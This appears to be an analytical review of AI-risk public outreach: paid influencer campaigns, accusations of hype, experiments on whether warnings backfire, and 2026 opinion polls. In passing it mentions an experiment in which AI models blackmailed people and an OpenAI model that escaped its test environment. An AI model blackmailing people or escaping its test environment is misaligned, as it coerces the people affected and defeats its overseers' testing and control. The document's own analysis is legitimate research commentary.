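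Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or organisations with a stake in avoiding regulation, including the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Leading the Future, a political group that the firm helps to fund. Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss the fears as corporate hype.

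The timing doesn't show that the attacks were coordinated. If a claim that AI companies are endangering everyone gets 173 million views, people who dislike it will object in the same week without anyone organising them. The 10,000 posts were found through keyword searches for attacks, so they don't show what share of the whole conversation was hostile. Johnston's evidence that interested parties took part in the attacks is stronger than the evidence that they arranged them.

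A longer attack, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), compared AI safety experts to those who had worked on online disinformation, and called them partisans posing as neutral. It faulted METR for its chief executive's support for open borders and for working with the RAND Corporation, which gets over half its money from the US government. These criticisms don't help readers judge whether METR's tests are accurate, though readers could reasonably take an interest in them.

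### Creators paid to defend the industry

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, rests on firmer evidence. It concludes that over 80 influencers on X likely received money to share articles about AI, most of which favoured the industry. The campaigns ran for more than a year, apparently through the influencer marketing company Urban Legend, which declined to comment.

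Model Republic followed the shortened links that influencers posted. A reader who clicks one passes almost instantly through an intermediate site that records which influencer and campaign the click came from. Model Republic found over 8,000 posts with such links, mostly about subjects other than AI, and at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Many of the links carried a tag naming the company Urban Legend. In an archived copy of its terms, the company promised creators a fee for each tracked result, such as a click or a sign-up.

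The investigators found no receipts for individual posts, so they write "likely". It is also mostly unclear who hired Urban Legend. One post was labelled as an advert and named Build American AI, a group with ties to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Other campaigns promoted articles that suited the chipmaker Nvidia, but that doesn't show Nvidia paid for them. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI, and whoever was behind those seems to have used the same kind of undisclosed promotion.

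Model Republic has the same allegiance here as in Johnston's article, but readers don't have to trust it as much this time because it published the data and anyone can follow a link.

Build American AI also offered TikTok creators with medium-sized followings $5,000 a video, according to Huxiu's account of WIRED's reporting. The scripted message was that safety rules would make the United States lose the technology race with its rivals. Leading the Future, which is behind the group, says it has raised or secured promises of more than $140 million, over 17 times the maximum budget of Protect What's Human. Brockman is among its donors, but OpenAI told WIRED that the company itself had no link to the group and had given it nothing.

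From what reporters have established, the industry's campaigns controlled what creators said more tightly than the Frame Fellowship did, and those run through Urban Legend mostly hid the payment. If Hossenfelder's account is accurate, an offer from the other side was at least as controlling as Build American AI's. A creator who has read about all of these has reason to be wary of any email about AI that offers payment.

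### Warnings as hype, or as a bid for regulation

People accused those who warn about AI of commercial motives long before Coxon. In 2023, many researchers and executives signed a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy*, an article quoted by fromjason.xyz, pointed out that executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had just spent weeks asking governments for limited regulation. Several researchers and critics said in the article that the companies' proposed rules looked weak and self-serving.

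One of two theories behind these accusations is the hype theory, that warnings of catastrophe attract investors because a product that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of escaping AI attract the press and impress investors while drawing attention away from the companies' environmental harm. Huxiu gives the example of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which the company warned that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold and offered a powerful model to 12 organisations at $125 per million tokens (word fragments) of output. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use, so the warning is less clearly a sales pitch.

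On the other theory, big companies want rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. If a licence costs $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend all of its revenue. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political groups funded by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump say safety campaigners promote regulation that would favour Anthropic. Two of the movement's largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. The company replies that good rules mean more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

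Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its approach to safety, denies that campaigners are trying to help the AI companies. But he thinks many risk being too close to the companies to propose policies that would hurt those businesses. This is more plausible than a plot because it doesn't require bad faith. A campaigner with friends at Anthropic may sincerely find a policy more reasonable if it doesn't hurt the company.

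David Sacks, then an adviser to Trump, made a broader accusation in November 2025, saying that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires had spent $1 billion to manufacture public distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). He drew on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict rules and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors. Critics can fairly point out this concentration, which makes the groups less independent of one another than they look. Claiming that the money created the distrust requires much more evidence. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind jobs and relationships, so any distrust the donors did create mostly concerns subjects that matter less to them.

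Sacks thinks the warnings are meant to hold the industry back, but Marx thinks they help it raise money. A listener can check which theory fits a speaker by looking at what the speaker asks for. An executive who calls for expensive licences might be protecting a business. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence, which the leading companies are trying to build, and it's hard to see how those companies would make money from a ban.

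*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the hype theory by saying that people with no company to promote were giving the same warning years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The book's authors say they told Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that founding OpenAI seemed foolish. They also note that in 2015 Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but left extinction out when he listed risks to Congress in 2023. Someone using the danger to win regulation would be expected to do the reverse.

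The page accuses executives of saying different things to different audiences, and its argument doesn't depend on readers trusting them. It says their motives have no bearing on how a superintelligent machine would behave. The same reasoning applies to the authors, who have a book to sell, because royalties don't make a forecast true or false.

### What a motive tells the listener

When a listener can't check the reasons for a warning, the speaker's motives affect how strong the warning is as evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. An independent expert would warn her 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing it raises her odds to 4 to 4, or 50%.

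She then learns that the expert was working for a sponsor and would have given the warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real. The warning is therefore no evidence either way, and she should return to 20%. Losing this reason to worry doesn't give her a reason to think AI is safe. To go below 20%, she would have to believe that sponsors pay more readily for false warnings than for true ones. Some people may believe this because they think a good argument shouldn't need paid speakers.

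Suspicion does much of the same damage even without proof. If the listener thinks the expert is equally likely to be independent or paid, she should expect a warning 85% of the time when the danger is real and 55% of the time when it is not. Hearing the warning then raises her estimate of the chance that the danger is real only to about 28%. So someone who thought Musk had an even chance of being right about Coxon would have reason to disregard most of the resignation's value as evidence, even though Musk had proved nothing.

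A second witness can repair some of this damage. Readers couldn't check for themselves Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe. Hubinger then confirmed it under his own name while still working at Anthropic, which gave people a reason to believe it that didn't depend on Coxon's character. His confirmation was evidence about what researchers think, though they could all be mistaken about AI. According to Johnston, Musk himself has backed finding ways to slow the most advanced development, so he evidently didn't think a staged warning must be false.

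A speaker's motive matters less when the claim can be checked, but it still hints at what the speaker might have left out. A viewer who knows that a safety group paid for a video about the blackmail experiment has reason to look up what happened when the researchers removed the threat. If an industry group paid for the video, she might look up the 96% blackmail rate instead.

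## Experiments on AI risk messages

In most experiments on AI risk messages, people became somewhat more concerned after a warning. Experiments on other subjects also suggest that messages rarely backfire. But researchers have hardly tested how people respond when they can see that the speaker wants to persuade or recruit them. A viewer who suspects that a video has a hidden sponsor, for example, might end up less worried about AI than before watching it. If most viewers reacted this way, groups that warn about AI would do better to keep quiet.

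### How often messages reverse opinion

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that Iraq had them. Other researchers have mostly failed to find this "backfire effect".

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock report three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. They gave randomly chosen people evidence or arguments for one side, then checked whether those who held the opposite view had moved further away. They found no sign of this, even in conditions that should have favoured it.

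A review from the same year, *Searching for the Backfire Effect* by Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer, covers several failed replications. In one of them, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no reliable backfire effect. The reviewers concluded that the effect isn't robust and that poor measurement makes it hard to study. If people answer a vague question a little differently each time, some will give a lower answer after a message just by chance. A researcher who singles those people out afterwards will seem to have found a backfire effect.

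An ordinary argument about AI is therefore unlikely to reverse opinion across a whole audience. But these experiments mostly compare averages, so a minority could have turned against the message unnoticed. The participants also read the material in a survey from researchers who wanted only their answers, unlike a student society that wants new members.

### Headlines and articles

The largest experiments on extinction messages tested a different concern, raised by some critics, that talk of extinction distracts people from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's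 existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, or to a control group that read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

The table shows how far people who read the existential risk headlines differed from the control group.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
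| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions. If all were false and each had a 5% chance of looking true by luck, three or four would look true, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Both rises in the top row and the +0.18 remained significant after the correction. The −0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in the third and largest experiment.

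If answers on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of about one point, the increases in the top row correspond to a *d* of roughly 0.25. This effect is small by the usual rule of thumb, but people had read only five headlines.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people treat AI as human, accepts that this is evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that funding, expertise and regulators' attention could still shift. For example, an official might still worry as much about biased software but spend all their working time on superintelligence.

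The headlines also looked like journalism and mentioned no campaigners. The results are therefore a fair guide to how an extinction message affects readers who have little reason to suspect the messenger.

In May 2024, other researchers tested a longer text by having 877 American adults read a 405-word mock news article on the risks of AI, while 829 read a matching article on its benefits and 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The risk article covered everyday subjects such as jobs, health care, surveillance and schools. Compared with people who read only the definition, readers of the risk article expected worse effects from AI (by 0.80 on a seven-point scale), supported further AI development less (by 0.67) and considered federal regulation more important (by 0.21). The benefits article shifted opinions in the opposite direction, but by less.

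The risk article also made readers 0.22 points more inclined to say that science creates new problems instead of solving old ones. This is the closest these experiments came to finding wider harm, since a warning about one technology made people slightly more negative about science in general. However, the question was about what science does, and someone could answer it negatively while still thinking scientists are honest.

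The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. A study of backfiring especially needs to keep readers who click ahead because the first line strikes them as propaganda, though the rule makes sense if the aim is to learn how the article affects people who read it. The control group had no article, so the rule could only remove people from the other two groups.

Very short warnings have changed opinion less. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some people read one sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. 55% of them supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no such sentence and 59% of those who read a hopeful one. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

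### The Doomsday packet

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether opinions depend on how much writers describe AI in human terms, and found little or no effect. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they also gave 100 people a "Doomsday packet" of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. They kept the results of the 97 who passed a reading test.

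Afterwards, these people had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had changed as if they hadn't. For safety testing, the figure was 37. These figures measure how strong the evidence of a change is, not how large the change was.

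The evidence was inconclusive about whether views changed on the possibility of humans losing control of AI, which is closer to the main claim of an extinction message. It favoured no change in views on whether AI will replace human workers.

Hou and colleagues compared people's answers before and after they read the packet, without a comparison group. The question about society was the same both times, but the questions about safety testing and loss of control were different, and everyone answered the two sets in the same order. If the later questions about testing tended to produce gloomier answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if the packet had no effect. The result on society is therefore more trustworthy than the one on testing.

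### Whether concern lasts or leads to action

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested speeches instead of articles. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement in which a fictional politician said that AI and automation would help the economy, harm it, or have uncertain effects, and others read no statement. The pessimistic politician warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. None of the statements was about extinction.

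Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points. It also increased worries about job losses, mostly among people who had been optimistic about AI. This is the opposite of a boomerang effect, in which a message pushes people away from its position, although people might have been warier of a real politician seeking their votes.

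The pessimistic statement had no clear effect on whether people were willing to sign a petition about AI. According to the paper's subtitle, politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people, but willingness to sign fell after the other two statements, by 3 points after the optimistic one and 3.5 after the balanced one. About 43% of people said they would sign one of the petitions, but only around 3% did. Campaigners who rely on stated intentions could therefore overestimate the number of signatures by a factor of about 14.

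About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found that the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted. With roughly 750 people per group, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of two or three points. The US election and the collapse of the German government also happened between the two surveys. Still, the effect of a single statement about AI seems to wear off quickly, and a bad reaction to one might too, though nobody has checked whether distrust of a speaker fades as fast.

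### Which warnings people choose

The best-known evidence against extinction messages comes from people who want AI risk outreach to succeed. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

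Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Jobs did best overall, with children also near the top. Existential risk did worst, coming last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

This method is good at separating messages that people might all rate 4 out of 5 if asked about each one separately. But each time people pick one message as best, they also have to pick another as worst. Scores based on these choices average zero, so some messages must score below zero however good they all are. If the message on jobs would raise a person's concern by 5 points and the one on extinction by 2, she might well pick the extinction message as worst every time, even though it would have made her more concerned.

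Trippenbach and colleagues found good evidence that extinction messages are less compelling than messages about jobs and children. But they couldn't tell whether extinction messages backfire, because they didn't measure opinions before and after the messages and had no control group that received none.

They explain the poor result partly by people's tendency to shut out reminders of death. This doesn't fit the ranking very well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably remind people of death too, yet did better than those about existential risk. Their other explanation, that an AI takeover is too far from anything people have experienced, fits better.

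Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen message could also give a whole theme a low score. This happened to mental health, which would have scored about zero without a message about an AI therapist that made the user doubt reality.

People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely saw their own job as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the warning they find most compelling may not be the one that gets them to write to a representative.

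An extinction message might also work better after other warnings. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. The groups were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one sequence worked with all four groups. It started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and ended with catastrophe. But a dial records whether people like what they hear, and they can like a warning without becoming more worried.

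### Arguments with and without objections

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, collected the main reasons for thinking that AI could end or permanently disempower humanity. They also tested the arguments on about 570 Americans, in a poll they call small and scrappy. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, describes the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

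People first estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%.

That means about 100 people went up and 75 went down. If each person who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The arguments probably helped a little, but the poll doesn't rule out that they had no effect.

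In smaller rounds, where each argument had counterarguments listed under it, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the evidence that people moved down in these rounds is stronger than the evidence that they moved up in the main one. However, Grace and Young didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments. They changed the survey between rounds and may have made other changes at the same time.

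A page that lists objections without answering them gives readers arguments for both sides, so a reader who comes away less worried may have understood it correctly. Calling that a boomerang effect would be a stretch. Whether answering the objections would help is a general question about two-sided messages.

The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use often, did worst at raising estimates. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested that readers had moved towards the experts' figure. The argument told them that experts give extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but the average reader had started at 24%. A reader who moved a quarter of the way towards 5% would end up at about 19%. If the commenter is right, the message lowered concern without making anyone annoyed or suspicious, and an observer who knew only that estimates had fallen might wrongly blame reactance.

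Grace and Young also presented a dummy argument as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. It consisted only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the 11 arguments, but it was among the worst at raising risk estimates. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

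How compelling people find an argument is evidently a poor guide to whether it changes their minds. The experts in Field's experiment also rated Stuart Russell's explanation of the alignment problem more highly than the other readings on risk, but it didn't change their opinions noticeably more. This is another reason for caution about the 2025 message test, since choosing the most compelling message is similar to rating readings.

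### Interested audiences and helpful answers

People at a talk on AI risk have usually chosen to be there. Before Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026, 93% of the 89 attendees in Kestin and Soares's matched sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In an earlier survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. A talk that appeals to attendees like these could still irritate undergraduates like those surveyed.

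The people who left early are unlikely to have cancelled out the average increase in this survey. The 89 people who answered both surveys raised their estimates by 6.4 points on average, or about 570 points in total. To offset that, the 40 people who answered only the first survey would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points each, and only 6 of the 89 lowered theirs at all. This calculation leaves out anyone who answered neither survey and anyone who saw the title of the talk and stayed home.

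The lack of a comparison group matters more. After an hour on any alarming subject, people might give higher estimates just because the danger is fresh in their minds. Kestin and Soares could have tested this by inviting twice as many people as the room would hold, assigning the seats at random, and sending both surveys to everyone.

Participants may also give the answers they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. At Harvard, people answered the same questions a second time just after hearing Soares explain why he expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. They could easily guess which answers he hoped for, and he was also one of the paper's two authors. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure, and made the survey anonymous to reduce it. Kestin also put objections to Soares during the event, so the audience didn't hear only his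 side.

Demand effects are a bigger worry in *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety. Wilson had 100 people each read one of four short texts on AI risk, then asked whether the reading had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. They could answer "less concerned", "no change", or slightly, moderately or much "more concerned". In total, 79% said they were more concerned and 2% said they were less concerned.

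Three of the five possible answers reported more concern, as Wilson hoped, and only one reported less. If people had picked answers at random, 60% would have reported more concern, and the average score on his scale of −1 to 3 would have been 1.0, compared with the 1.5 he found. Participants clearly weren't picking at random, because then about 20% would have said they were less concerned. But participants can infer from the scale what the researcher expects, and those who want to be helpful can easily answer accordingly.

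He also asked people how their concern had changed instead of measuring it before and after. Twenty of the 100 participants were friends and family who knew he was asking, and some of them had probably already heard his arguments about AI risk. He didn't include a control group that read something else.

Wilson reports an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228 for concern, which measures how much the four texts differed from one another in their effect. It would be zero if all four had increased concern by the same large amount, so it doesn't support his conclusion that the texts had a moderate impact. The differences favoured a story about gradually losing control of AI, but they could easily have been due to chance.

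His pilot can't show how much the texts changed anyone's opinion. It is weak evidence against strong backfiring, since participants could have said they were less concerned and almost nobody did. But people who found the text manipulative, especially those who would be seeing him at dinner, might have been too polite to say so.

### An experiment with three labels

None of these studies of AI risk messages varied how strongly people felt that someone was trying to persuade them, or measured whether their trust in the messenger changed. They are therefore fairly good evidence that warnings about AI don't usually reverse opinion, but they provide almost no evidence about what happens when an audience notices persuasive intent.

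One experiment in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) came close to testing whether AI risk messages backfire when audiences detect persuasive intent. People talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Beforehand, some read no warning, some read a general warning, and some read the general warning plus a description of the chatbot's specific motives. A similar experiment could use a human writer and a message about AI risk.

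Everyone in it would read the same 500 words by the same AI researcher, apart from a control group that read about something unrelated. Only a line at the top would differ:

- **Neutral:** the author wrote this for a public library's guide to AI.
- **Advocacy:** the author wrote this for a campaign that wants voters to support strict limits on AI.
- **Recruitment:** the author wrote this for a group that hopes readers will join it and work on AI safety.

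The author should stay the same because people might otherwise react to how expert the writer seems. The researchers could also avoid deceiving anyone by getting a library, a campaign and a student group to commission the text together, so that all three labels are true.

Participants would answer the same questions about AI before reading, right after reading and a few weeks later. They would also answer separate questions about whether the author was trying to change their minds, was honest and knew the subject. They would report their anger and their trust in other people who warn about AI, and write down what they had been thinking. Each participant would see only one label, which makes it harder to guess what the researchers expect.

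The control group would show whether a label caused a boomerang effect or only weakened the message, and the question about honesty would measure any loss of credibility.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose the neutral version has a *d* of 0.25, roughly what Hoes and Gilardi's headlines achieved, and the recruitment label halves it, as the secret instructions did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference of 0.125, the researchers would need about 1,000 people per group, or 4,000 in all. About 2,000 would be enough if they adjusted for people's earlier answers and these correlated at 0.7 with the later ones. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that for each of their experiments.

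Placing the label before the text would test forewarning. The physics student found out afterwards, so another version should reveal the purpose only after people finish reading. This would need extra groups, but it could show whether it is better for an organiser to mention recruitment at the start or end of a talk.

People in a paid survey also tend to read to the end, whereas a student who sees a recruitment poster can walk past it. The researchers could let participants stop reading at any time without losing pay, and count how many stopped under each label. They should then ask everyone the final questions, including those who stopped after the first line.

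## What polls show about concern and trust

Polls can show whether the public resembles an audience that has rejected warnings about AI risk, but they can't measure the effect of any one warning. Unlike researchers running an experiment, pollsters don't control what people read beforehand. Their respondents may have heard about AI risk from the news, a paid video or a worried relative, or not at all.

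American polls from 2026 mostly don't fit the pattern expected if AI risk outreach had backfired. In that case, few people would worry that AI could threaten humanity, and they might worry less after a burst of publicity than before it. If persuasive intent had put them off, many would also think that the people giving the warnings had something to gain. However, the polls cover opinions about AI much better than opinions about the people who warn about it.

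### Concern in September 2026

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of all adults, 38% were very concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. It also found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slow development, and 9% opposed them. Quinnipiac's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released a day earlier, found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails.

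The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast". Around eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

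Quinnipiac's pollsters also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Respondents could choose only one, even if both terrified them, so the result isn't necessarily bad news for campaigners who warn mainly about AI escaping control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. If so, many of those who chose human misuse probably worry about autonomous AI as well. The 52% may also include people who accept that AI could cause human extinction, since a person with a powerful enough AI system might be able to kill everyone.

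### Why the percentages differ

Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September about the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Of these, 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% called it significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). But in a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, only 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

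Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but the polls could differ even if it didn't. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% could call it a moderate risk, be somewhat concerned and still say extinction is unlikely.

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%. The average was 26%, pulled up by people who gave very high figures, while the most common answer was about 1%. In a survey earlier that year, the organisation offered verbal answers instead of percentages, and an estimated 66% of the public considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". Campaigners and sceptics could therefore each quote a figure from these surveys to support their view.

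Support for halting AI development seems to be lower when people can choose a slowdown instead, although the Quinnipiac and Politico questions also differed in other ways. Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, and 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. In the Politico poll, 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. The CBS poll also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

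Poll results can also depend on who is surveyed and which answers are offered. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of voters in another September poll thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll. The 14-point gap between these polls, taken about two weeks apart, is not good evidence that public opinion shifted.

### Before and after September

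Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown soon afterwards. If warnings like these had backfired with the public, polls that repeat the same question should show concern falling. The table shows the share of people who chose the more worried answer.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | March 2026: little different | September 2026: 53% |
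| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | August 2026: 36% | September 2026: 39% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 2023: 42% | 2026: 61% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 2023: 45% | 2026: 44% |

*Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports the Reuters/Ipsos figures. The rise is small. If each poll had 1,000 respondents and opinion hadn't changed, the two results would still differ by at least 3 points about one time in six. However, 39% was the highest figure since the pollsters began asking in March. In the same September poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad.

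Quinnipiac's question is about daily life, so a person could become much more worried about extinction without changing their answer. Many people were also pessimistic well before September. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March, 57% disagreed that AI's benefits outweigh its downsides and 34% agreed (The Washington Times, 2026).

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers a much longer period. The one-point fall among conservatives is far too small to count as a boomerang, but dislike of the people giving the warnings may have kept their concern from rising as much as liberals' did. Conservatives may instead have followed President Trump, who has played down the danger. Some people may also have changed their political label since 2023, so the two groups may not contain the same sort of people.

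An earlier burst of publicity came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction risk from AI. Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, once in April and again in June, a few days after the statement. The share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%, and the share who didn't worry at all fell from 27% to 24%. A random June respondent had about a 52% chance of being more worried than a random April respondent, where 50% would mean no difference. This is some evidence that the statement didn't backfire with the public, but many June respondents may never have heard of it.

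### Being worried and thinking it matters

People can be concerned about AI without ranking it among the country's most important issues. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

About 2% of voters both thought extinction was likely and put AI in their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction was likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes the 7% and 5% figures imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made people hardly more likely to name AI as a leading issue. Those who named it without expecting extinction may have been thinking of jobs or their children.

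Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports a similar result from 1,012 likely voters surveyed on 11–14 June. Given 16 issues, 1% chose AI as the biggest and 4% chose it first or second. Questions like this rank AI against issues such as the price of food, and the results don't distinguish a voter who ranks AI third from one who has never thought about it.

People can see AI as very dangerous and still vote on other issues. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *The Terminator*, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Someone who feels this way has accepted much of the warning but has no reason to rank AI above problems a politician might fix. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and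 that opinion could then change quickly.

Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, reported in January that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen more than any other. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's flat results on daily life, because AI can become more important to people without more of them expecting harm from it. For example, if 53 in every 100 people expect AI to do them more harm than good in both March and September, the number of those 53 who call it a top issue could still rise from 3 to 15. Blue Rose also published its finding before Quinnipiac's March poll, so the rise it found can't show how people reacted to the warnings in September.

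ITIF, a Washington think tank, criticizes the firm's AI polling in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). It complains that one survey led with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and buried an almost even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future. But a person can consistently be optimistic about AI and think superintelligence would be harmful, especially if they don't expect anyone to build it. ITIF's stronger objection is that the survey tested a political advert with a baseless claim that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. Neither objection affects the ranking of issues.

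In an AP-NORC survey just before the November elections, voters still put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). But in a separate poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, perhaps because a data centre is tangible and a local council can refuse it.

None of these polls isolates the effect of AI risk outreach. Over the same months, Americans were hearing about rogue AI agents, company leaders' calls for a slowdown, and arguments over data centres in the midterm campaigns. Any of these could have made AI seem more important even if campaign groups had done nothing. Outreach may also have raised concern while the industry's adverts lowered it, which would leave the average unchanged.

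Comparing states might help to separate these influences. The Future of Life Institute started its 2026 advertising campaign in five states, so pollsters could have questioned people there and in similar states before and after the adverts ran. With 1,000 people in each group each time, they would have had a good chance of detecting only effects of about 9 percentage points or more. They would also have needed to ask further questions to find out whether noticing persuasive intent made the adverts less effective.

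### Distrust of AI companies

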